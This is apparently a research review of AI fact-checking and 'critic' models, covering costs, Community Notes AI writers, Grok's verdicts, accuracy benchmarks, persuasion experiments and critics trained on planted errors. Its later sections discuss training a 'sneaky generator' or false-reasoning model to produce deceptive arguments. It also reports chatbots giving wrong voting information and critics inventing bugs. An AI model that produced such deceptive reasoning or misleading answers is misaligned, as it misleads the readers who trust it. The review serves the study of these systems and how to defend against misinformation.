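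The same problem arises when a false health claim cites a real paper. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, found that the fact-checking models of the time struggled to use the cited passages to refute such claims, and that the passages could mislead language models into accepting them. Current models are much stronger, but some of the difficulty doesn't depend on the model. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for evidence that supports a claim until the reader learns the missing context, and its method doesn't solve such cases.

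### Four tools for readers

Forethought's first sketch extends Community Notes to the whole web. A small card would appear beside a questionable claim on any page if a large majority of readers would find it helpful. On the asthma post, the card would mention the closed ward.

The second tool, rhetoric highlighting, would catch smaller faults by underlining loaded language, selective quotation, hidden assumptions and citations that don't support the author's claims, with a one-line explanation of each. Without knowing anything about the hospital, it could flag "choking" as loaded and the jump from "since" to "because" as an unsupported inference. Writers could also run it on their own drafts, like a spelling checker.

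Reliability tracking would judge people instead of texts. It would collect a public figure's past statements and score whether the factual claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Forethought notices that this could reward people for being boring or for deleting old mistakes, and suggests tracking those habits as well. The fourth tool, provenance tracing, would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. A reader could then see that ten articles about the filters all rely on one post. (A fifth sketch proposes tests of how honest and unbiased AI systems themselves are.)

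Early versions of some of these tools exist. Forethought expects the technology to be less of an obstacle than getting people to use the tools and trust the right ones. Most people won't go looking for a critic, so it would probably have to be built into a browser or platform they already use.

### What would a check cost?

Forethought guesses that a model would output about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to check a short post, including its reasoning about whether the post needs a note. It puts the cost at $0.01 to $0.10. If 10,000 people read the post, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

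This estimate covers the thinking and writing but not the research. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, 1,000 tokens of output now cost 2 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, and 0.05 cents with its small model, Haiku 5.5. A web search costs 1 cent, and an average web page is about 2,500 tokens long. With Opus, a critic that ran three searches and read five pages would spend 3 cents on searching, 5 on reading and 2 on writing. The total of 10 cents is at the top of Forethought's range. With Haiku, the total would be just over 3 cents, almost all of it for the searches. Neither total includes the cost of reading the lists of search results.

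Measured costs are similar. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports about 1 cent per claim with small models and 3 cents for GPT-4o with web search. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports 1.3 cents in model costs for a claim with an image, using a service for non-urgent work. Whole articles cost more. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues had an AI agent check false articles written by other models, and estimated an average of 17.9 cents to check an article that had cost 1.45 cents to generate. Searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. At Anthropic's search price, the total would be about 11 cents.

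The twelvefold gap that Huang and colleagues found is close to the tenfold one in Brandolini's law. Gurwinder's *The Cure to Misinformation is More Misinformation* cites the law as a reason to think that moderators will never keep up, but a critic only has to check what people read, and many of the propaganda posts in OpenAI's reports had hardly any readers. X's largest feed contains about 24,400 posts a day. Checking them all at 10 cents each would cost around $2,400 a day, or $890,000 a year, which a large platform could afford.

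It costs much more to check everything that one person reads. Forethought assumes 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page, and five calls to a model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens a call:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

It estimated the cost at $1 or more an hour, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Companies charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the real cost is between the two columns below. The prices for the 4.5 models are what Anthropic charged around the time Forethought was writing.

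| Model | Cost per hour if all tokens are input | Cost per hour if all tokens are output |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Opus 4.5 | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $12.00 | $60.00 |
| Fable 5.2 | $24.00 | $120.00 |

The small model has become ten times cheaper, and OpenAI charges business customers the same price for its own small model, GPT-6 Luna. The stronger models are still too expensive for everyday reading. If one sentence in ten needed a search, searches would add another 60 cents an hour.

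Sharing the cost of a check among readers solves the problem for popular pages. Checking one page takes 100,000 tokens, which cost at most $2 with Opus 5.5, or 0.02 cents per reader if 10,000 people read it. But a private conversation with a chatbot has only one reader, so the cost of checking it can't be shared. Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier used such conversations.

On X, volunteers' time is scarcer than money. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear to everyone, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer. SpaceXAI's system therefore deletes its own notes when they seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

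### Who would control the critic?

A critic that annotates the whole internet would greatly influence what people believe, and somebody would have to decide what counts as true. Gurwinder objects to any policing of information from the top, because the internet is too vast and unpredictable. A critic that adds a note and leaves the post in place is at least milder than a censor. As a further safeguard, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AIs both write notes but only people rate them, and X adopted this.

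Requiring approval from people who usually disagree makes it hard for one political camp to control the notes, but that approval measures agreement, not truth. A correct note won't appear if one side refuses to accept it, which seems most likely on the subjects where people most need one. Forethought would also have a model predict readers' approval, so that notes could appear sooner, and adjust the prediction to each site's readers. A site whose readers all believe the same falsehood might then get no notes about it. Even on X, models filter what the raters see. In the table of posts above, SpaceXAI's system discarded its drafts for 88% of the posts it had written about, before any rater saw them.

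Bias can also enter through the choice of what to check. A critic could be right every time and still mislead people if it examined one party's claims twice as often as the other's, which would be a kind of paltering. Checking its notes one by one would not reveal this, so outsiders would need a record of every claim it considered, including those it skipped. Forethought's "flip tests" address another form of bias by swapping the party or company in an otherwise identical case and measuring whether the AI's answer changes. Researchers can also compare how different groups receive the notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), for example, separated the ratings by the raters' ideology.

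Owners have more direct power. SpaceXAI's writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed to everyone in June 2026, and the same company sets the rules for rival AI writers. The company's defence is that the process is open. The writer's code, the scoring algorithm and its data are public, and the writer has to use the same interface and meet the same quotas as its competitors. Outsiders can therefore look for favouritism, but they can't stop the owner from changing the rules or closing the programme. Meta, for example, ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes.

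Governments might pressure the critic's owner or use the critic themselves. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, warn that states and other political actors already use digital platforms to track and influence citizens, and may use the data to suppress dissent. A critic that annotates every page a person visits must process those pages, so its operator could learn what each person reads. Running a small model on the reader's own device would avoid some of this exposure, though its web searches could still reveal what the person is reading.

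Rival critics would make it harder for any one owner or government to control the verdict. X already has some competition among AI note writers. Of the 32 accounts that have submitted AI-written notes for rating, 19 are still active, although SpaceXAI runs several accounts itself. But competition can also help liars, because Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them badly and perhaps to build rival tools. Readers who can't tell which article to trust may not be able to tell which critic to trust either. Publishing each critic's results on the same set of claims with known answers would help, if people trust whoever chose the claims.

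The legal risk is greatest for reliability tracking, because it rates named people. Forethought suggests that an operator trying to avoid lawsuits publish the method and make clear that the ratings are only the method's output, which would help to show good faith. But any automatic method will sometimes be wrong, and someone it falsely rates as a liar may still sue. Small organisations could find even a weak lawsuit too expensive to fight, which would leave the ratings to large companies with lawyers and their own interests.

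## How accurate are automated fact-checkers, and do readers heed them?

The best recent systems judge most claims correctly when a professional fact-checker has already published an answer. They make many more mistakes when they have to find and weigh the evidence themselves. Readers tend to follow the verdict in both cases, so a wrong check can do harm.

### Tests on real claims

Many researchers test their systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, a system chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking. *ClaimCheck* reports that GPT-4o chose the correct verdict 53.2% of the time without looking anything up, while one of the best systems with access to evidence did so 75.2% of the time.

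A system can reach the right verdict by luck, so the yearly AVeriTeC contest counts a correct verdict only if the system also submits evidence close enough to what human annotators found (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). In 2025 the winner scored 33% on 1,000 new claims, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Entrants could use only open models on modest hardware, with a minute per claim, so this was not the best that AI could do at the time. The score also depended on how the organisers compared the evidence. Under their older method, the fifth-placed system would have scored 49%, the highest of the top five.

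The 2026 contest used claims that come with images and allowed commercial models. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of six teams scored 54.5% on 352 claims. The team whose system costs about 1.3 cents a claim came third with 35%. Of the claims, 78% were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have got 78% of the verdicts right. This is a good reason not to trust a fact-checker's accuracy figure without knowing what share of the test claims were false.

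The 54.5% may be too low, however. Another AI model graded the evidence, and its grades correlated with human grades at only about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between human graders. Some teams probably lost points for good evidence that differed from what the annotators had chosen.

Political claims are harder to score because many are partly true. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. Standard models without web search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning added little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles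 were online. Given summaries of those articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts and covered the claims in the test, so a model mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its rating. The 0.90 therefore doesn't measure accuracy on new claims. Matching claims to existing fact-checks is still useful, because people repeat false claims long after someone has refuted them.

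Automated fact-checkers score higher when the choice is simpler. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which searched the web and labeled recent political headlines true, false or unverifiable. The model was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of headline and on whether it searched left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. The researchers had told it to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so it could often look up the answer.

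All these models now have stronger successors, which would probably score higher. But some of the remaining errors occur because the relevant source isn't online, and a better model couldn't read it either.

### Where do the errors come from?

Much of the difficulty lies in finding evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when systems used evidence chosen by human annotators instead of evidence they had found themselves. Some evidence is lost when web pages are saved. In the image contest, many of the pages the organisers had saved were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices. The winning team downloaded them again with better software and got 24% more text about the claims.

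Success on one subject may not carry over to another. The best system in the tests by Usmanova and colleagues had a macro F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims but only 0.31 on social media claims about the climate. The most accurate model on the climate claims, which was right 62% of the time, was an older one that had learned only from the wording of claims and never saw any evidence. Bad evidence had apparently misled the systems that searched for evidence, and the wording of the claims must have revealed some of the answers.

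Systems are also poor at recognising that a question is open. The correct verdict was "not enough evidence" for only about 21 claims in the image contest, and the winning system scored zero on them. No system did well on the seven or so claims with conflicting evidence. These samples are too small for a precise estimate, but the weakness matters because the claims people argue about most are often those without a clear answer.

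Breaking news combines several of these problems. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes large amounts of old war footage passed off as new and AI-generated videos of fake strikes, while many X users were asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, what was real. In September 2025, researchers set up a Google model to discuss the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and 34 people got replies saying he had not been murdered. The killing had happened only about a week earlier, so it was probably missing from the model's training data.

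Recent claims aren't always harder to check, though. In the image contest, the winner scored 73% on claims from after January 2025 and 53% on older ones. There were only 22 recent claims, but Cao and colleagues point out that evidence about recent events may be easier to find. Claims are probably hardest to check in the first hours or days, before anyone has published a reliable account.

Researchers know much less about how accurate automated fact-checkers are in smaller languages, because most of these tests use claims in English and many concern American politics. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) examines how models' fact-checking performance varies by region. A critic that works well on claims about the US Congress may have little to search when checking a claim about a provincial council in a country with few online newspapers.

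### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes on X is a large public trial of AI fact-checking. AI writers can propose notes once they qualify, and human raters decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues explain that a new AI writer starts with 50 test notes, at least 95% of which must have working links. After that, its daily limit depends on how often raters approve its notes rather than reject them. A net approval rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

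Raters reject or ignore most proposed notes, whether people or AI wrote them. Still, the number of notes that X shows each day has grown by 86% since AI writers joined in September 2025. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote just over half of those shown, though its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. AI and human writers often covered different posts. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by people.

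Those figures come from the company that runs the system. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports an independent trial, in which Li and Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to everyone | 13.07% | 18.02% |
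| Rated not helpful overall | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

The AI notes appeared less often, but they were also written later. At the time, an AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write about any post immediately. Notes that arrive late get fewer ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Individual ratings, which avoid much of this problem, favoured the AI. Politically moderate raters scored its notes about 10 percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes again scored higher for helpfulness, but the difference between how many AI and human notes would have appeared was too small to rule out chance. The AI did particularly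 well on health and conspiracy theories and had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

There is less evidence on whether the notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was done before AI writers joined. A similar check of AI-written notes would be more useful than another comparison of ratings.

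### Asking a chatbot

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer within seconds, without waiting for a note. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted almost 1.7 million English requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. A later version of their count is about 1.56 million.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 fact-check requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the main posts people asked about, only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, and 84% had no note, not even a proposed one. Grok therefore answers many questions about posts that have no Community Note.

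When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If Grok is right, people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. Community Notes can't help with accurate posts because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, though volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on these posts.

Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts for Renault's group, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). An earlier analysis of 100 posts had found a wider gap, 54.5% against 64.0%. Even with similar agreement rates, Grok could make very different mistakes from a professional.

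Wack and Warren also had Perplexity check a sample of Grok's verdicts. It agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be, since both AI systems may rely on the same web pages. Readers will often struggle to check Grok's answers themselves, because only 30% named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

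Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes research by Zhou and Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. If that continues, AI note writers will depend on a shrinking group of human raters.

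Chatbots make mistakes even on questions with an official answer. Before the US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

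Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

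### Most claims are true

A general critic would check far more true claims than false ones, so even a small error rate would be a serious problem. In an invented example, a platform checks 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are false. The checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
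| True claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |

The checker flags 67,000 claims, of which 18,000 are false, so about 27% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy is still almost 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because 98% of the claims are true.

Catching more false claims would hardly help. Even if the checker caught all 20,000, only 29% of its flags would be correct. For 90% to be correct, it would have to cut the share of true claims it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.2% or less. Current systems seem a long way from that. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 failed to confirm between 9% and 20% of the true headlines, although it called some of those unverifiable rather than false.

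Checking only what people already doubt helps much more. Suppose that half of the doubted claims are false, close to the share that Grok found on X. Of 20,000 doubted claims, the same checker would flag 9,000 false ones and 500 true ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. This assumes that doubted claims are no harder to check than others. But such a system never examines falsehoods that nobody doubts, and a false-reasoning model would be trained to produce those.

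### Do checks change minds?

Even a correct fact-check has to convince readers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments on conspiracy theories that were only days old. The first, in July 2024, involved 472 people who suspected a conspiracy shortly after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump. The second involved 1,042 people and followed the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

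The participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half were then assigned to discuss it with a Google Gemini model that argued against it. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with sources, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

In the Trump experiment, belief fell by 6.95 points more among people who had the debunking conversation than among those who talked about pets. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 7.48 points. The list of facts reduced belief by only about one point more than the conversation about pets. This suggests that short, fixed corrections may not work well, though the list covered the event in general and did not answer each person's theory.

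The result is surprising because almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had little to work with. It relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more on asking people for their evidence and reminding them how much was still unknown. People's trust in the official explanation didn't detectably change in that experiment, perhaps because there hardly was one, but it rose by about 5 points in the Kirk experiment.

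It is less clear whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. People who had been through the first debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most of the public. But only 270 of the original believers took part in this follow-up, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance. The larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment, which they had registered, found no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

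An earlier experiment had a much less encouraging result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by humans. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe.

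Human fact-checks improved readers' discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with them than with no checks, though that difference could be due to chance. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points, but that finding is weak because it rests on only two headlines.

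ChatGPT probably failed mainly because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, though it correctly identified 18 of the 20 false ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by persuading people to believe true headlines, which ChatGPT could seldom do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, counts "unsure" as a mistake and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, close to chance.

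That version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web, and DeVerna himself called it outdated in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. Experiments by He and colleagues, with 705 Americans, usefully update that work but don't replicate it exactly. People rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5, discussed the headline with GPT-5.1, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot. In the second, participants chose one.

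| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The newer chatbot succeeded where ChatGPT 3.5 had failed, because it recognised most true headlines and people believed it. But people also believed it when it was wrong, and a mistaken verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. The 49,000 wrong flags in the invented example would therefore lead many readers to doubt true claims. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because they already found the headline implausible.

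People's trust in a headline moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when the chatbot leaned the other way politically, although a true headline that didn't suit their politics gained less trust if they also saw the chatbot as distant from their views. The chatbot's brand may matter more than its politics. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

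Checks can also change what people do. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a Community Note appeared. Unlike the experiments, this study measured the behaviour of people who had not signed up to take part, but its result applies only to the few posts that get a note.

Relying on a checker may weaken people's own judgment over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items with and without an AI's help over a month. The participants did 21% better with the AI. But by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on new items without it than they had at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The study is small and needs repeating, but if the decline is real, people who consult an automated critic every day could become easier to fool when it is absent or wrong.

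## Does a critic trained on planted errors work on real claims?

Training on planted errors should make a critic better at finding planted errors. To be useful online, the critic must also find errors that nobody planted, in subjects without an answer key. Researchers call this transfer, meaning success on a different kind of task from the one used in training. The evidence for transfer is fairly good in code and mathematics, but there is very little for misinformation, where the most ambitious test mostly failed.

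### The first trained critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a critic at OpenAI to find faults in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Most of the training used ordinary mistakes, with the critic learning to imitate people's criticisms of summaries that models had written.

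The test used planted errors. People wrote an honest summary of a passage and then a misleading one, and recorded the flaw they had hidden in it. Others looked for faults, either alone or with up to eight suggestions from the critic. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The critic's skill therefore carried over from natural mistakes to planted ones. A critic trained on the output of false-reasoning models would have to carry its skill in the opposite direction, from planted mistakes to natural ones, but the result suggests that the two kinds have something in common.

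The critic's help did not noticeably increase the share of false alarms. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reported faults valid when readers had help and 73% when they had none. Readers could ignore bad suggestions, so these figures don't show how often the critic itself was wrong. Most of the extra faults readers found with help were minor.

Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to identify the flaw. They saw no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. A general critic may have the same limitation, and readers have little reason to believe a warning without an explanation.

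Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made planted errors the main training material. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and reviewed computer code. The training worked as follows:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. They ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
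3. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered code.
4. A second model learned to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT learned by reinforcement to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, and ordinary ChatGPT also outperformed them. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs, so the skill transferred, though with a smaller advantage. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, so this test can't show whether the critic finds natural bugs that people miss.

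In an experiment closer to that question, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the first contained only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, the critic found real mistakes in subjects that were rare in its training.

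In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was minor or not a problem at all. A general critic would mostly check text that looks fine, and if three out of four of its reports were similarly unhelpful, readers would soon stop looking at them.

CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more points caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers therefore had the critic write 28 candidate critiques and chose among them by quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus gave a more thorough critique with more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which setting was best. When people edited the critic's output, the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's work alone and were about as thorough.

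### What has replaced them

Both critics are now outdated. General-purpose models can do the same work, although their training may have included similar practice. *FindTheFlaws*, the collection of annotated errors by Recchia and colleagues, gives an idea of how well they do it. It contains long solutions and arguments in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Experts checked which were correct and marked or described the errors in the others. A model first has to say whether a solution is flawed and then explain the flaw, and another model compares its explanation with the experts'.

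The table shows how often the best of the tested models explained the error correctly.

| Material | Who made the errors | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Models, by accident | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Experts, on purpose | 69% | not measured |
| Questions that need a mathematical theorem | A model | 87% | not measured |
| Right verdicts on a program, for wrong reasons | A model | 40% | 26% |

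The models did at least as well on the accidental medical errors as on the errors that experts had planted in science solutions. The comparison isn't controlled, because the subjects differ, but it doesn't suggest that accidental errors are much harder to find. The human figure for medicine comes from one clinician, and a panel might have done better.

The last row covers errors like the one in the fake proof that 2 + 2 = 4, where the conclusion is right but the reasoning is wrong. Models and people both missed most of these. That matters online because a critic that recognises bad reasoning only when it leads to a false conclusion is checking the conclusion.

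Recchia and colleagues also tested whether seeing the correct solution helps a model find errors. They gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to identify the first error. It agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model working without the correct solution. The margins of error overlap, but the gap is in the expected direction, and a critic of online claims usually has no correct version to compare with.

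These models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, have stronger successors. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the collection's errors may differ from those of a model trained to deceive, which is a more lasting weakness.

### Two tests on misinformation

*LogicJitter* (Herranz-Celotti and Viviani, 2026) tested whether practising on logic puzzles makes a model better at spotting false news. A program generates puzzles about arithmetic, cause and effect, artificial grammars and the positions of objects, and plants an error in half of them. One puzzle gives 770 as the value of 7x³ for x = 7, when the correct value is 2,401. "A quaint crew" then says that this is fine, and the model has to decide whether the crew is right. The characters' nationalities, religions and jobs are random, so the model should learn to ignore who is speaking.

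The researchers trained two very small models, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2, on three collections: health claims, claims based on Wikipedia edits, and news articles. Only the first two include evidence. They trained some copies on a collection alone, some on a collection plus puzzles, and some on puzzles alone. The table shows the share of correct true-or-false verdicts.

| Model and training | Health claims | Wikipedia claims | News articles |
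|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, collection only | 31.4% | 55.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-2, collection and puzzles | 31.4% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-2, puzzles only | 37.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama, collection only | 60.7% | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama, collection and puzzles | 42.6% | 50.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama, puzzles only | 31.4% | 50.2% | 38.2% |

In this table, adding the puzzles clearly improved performance in two of six cases, seriously reduced it in one, and made almost no difference in the other three, although the paper states that they consistently improved it. Simpler versions of the puzzles had similarly mixed results.

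Some of the scores also suggest that the models weren't checking anything. About 31% of the health claims are true, and four training runs each scored 31.4% on them, which is what a model would get by answering "true" every time. The best score on health claims in the paper was 69.0%, about what a model would get by answering "false" every time.

The models trained only on puzzles are the purest test of transfer, and they did no better than guessing. An earlier draft of *LogicJitter* had more promising results. Puzzles without planted errors lowered GPT-2's accuracy on health claims from 54.9% to 42.1%, while puzzles with planted errors raised it to 66.2%. But in the published version, GPT-2 did better on health claims with the error-free puzzles. Larger models might learn more from such practice, or they might already have the logical skills it teaches.

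Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, trained models on invented errors that were much closer to the real ones, and got a much better result. They used Missci, the collection in which the hidden premises behind false health claims are written out. For each of a small set of real examples, they retrieved passages from the scientific paper that the claim misused and had OpenAI's GPT-5 invent new fallacies based on them. They then trained small models on the invented fallacies and tested how well the models sorted 454 real ones into nine types.

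With this training, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) went from 41% correct to 78%, and its macro F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.71. GPT-4 scored 0.65 without the training. To check whether the models were just learning the format of the answers, the researchers also trained one on nonsense text with the same labels. Its score fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.51, while training on the same number of invented fallacies raised it to 0.62, so the content of the fallacies made a difference.

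Training on invented errors did help with errors that people made in public, but the two sets were similar, since the invented fallacies were modelled on examples from the same collection and used its list of types. The test was also easier than a general critic's job, because the model was given the faulty premise and only had to say what was wrong with it. Every example contained a fallacy, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would wrongly find fault with sound arguments.

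Some of the improvement probably came from learning how the collection uses its labels. For one model, the F1 score for "fallacy of exclusion" rose from 0.11 to 0.95, while the score for "false equivalence" fell from 0.61 to 0.48. It seems unlikely that training greatly improved the model's general ability to detect one kind of bad reasoning while weakening its ability to detect another.

Poliakov and Shvai published the invented fallacies, which no medical expert had reviewed, and warned that someone could use them to spread health misinformation more effectively.

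### Does a critic need a trained liar?

None of these critics learned from a model trained to produce false reasoning. Saunders and colleagues used ordinary mistakes, McAleese and colleagues paid people to plant bugs, Herranz-Celotti and Viviani used a simple program, and Poliakov and Shvai prompted GPT-5. A laboratory that wants a better critic therefore has options other than training a model to produce false reasoning.

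McAleese and colleagues trained a version of CriticGPT only on critiques of unaltered code, and it did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 graded this comparison instead of people. The human ratings used in training were probably the problem. When contractors didn't know about a bug, they agreed less about which critique was better, so the critic learned from less consistent ratings. Planted bugs helped because somebody knew where they were. Natural mistakes should work too if experts mark them first, as they did for *FindTheFlaws*, but that takes a lot of expert time.

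The best evidence that errors from a model trained to deceive are useful comes from mathematics. The critic that Chen and colleagues trained against a "sneaky generator" also got better at finding errors that models had made by accident. A similar verifier by Juneja and colleagues helped other models avoid mistakes. Neither result shows that training a model to deceive produces more useful errors than simply asking a model to plant them, and math problems have an answer key, which most online claims lack.

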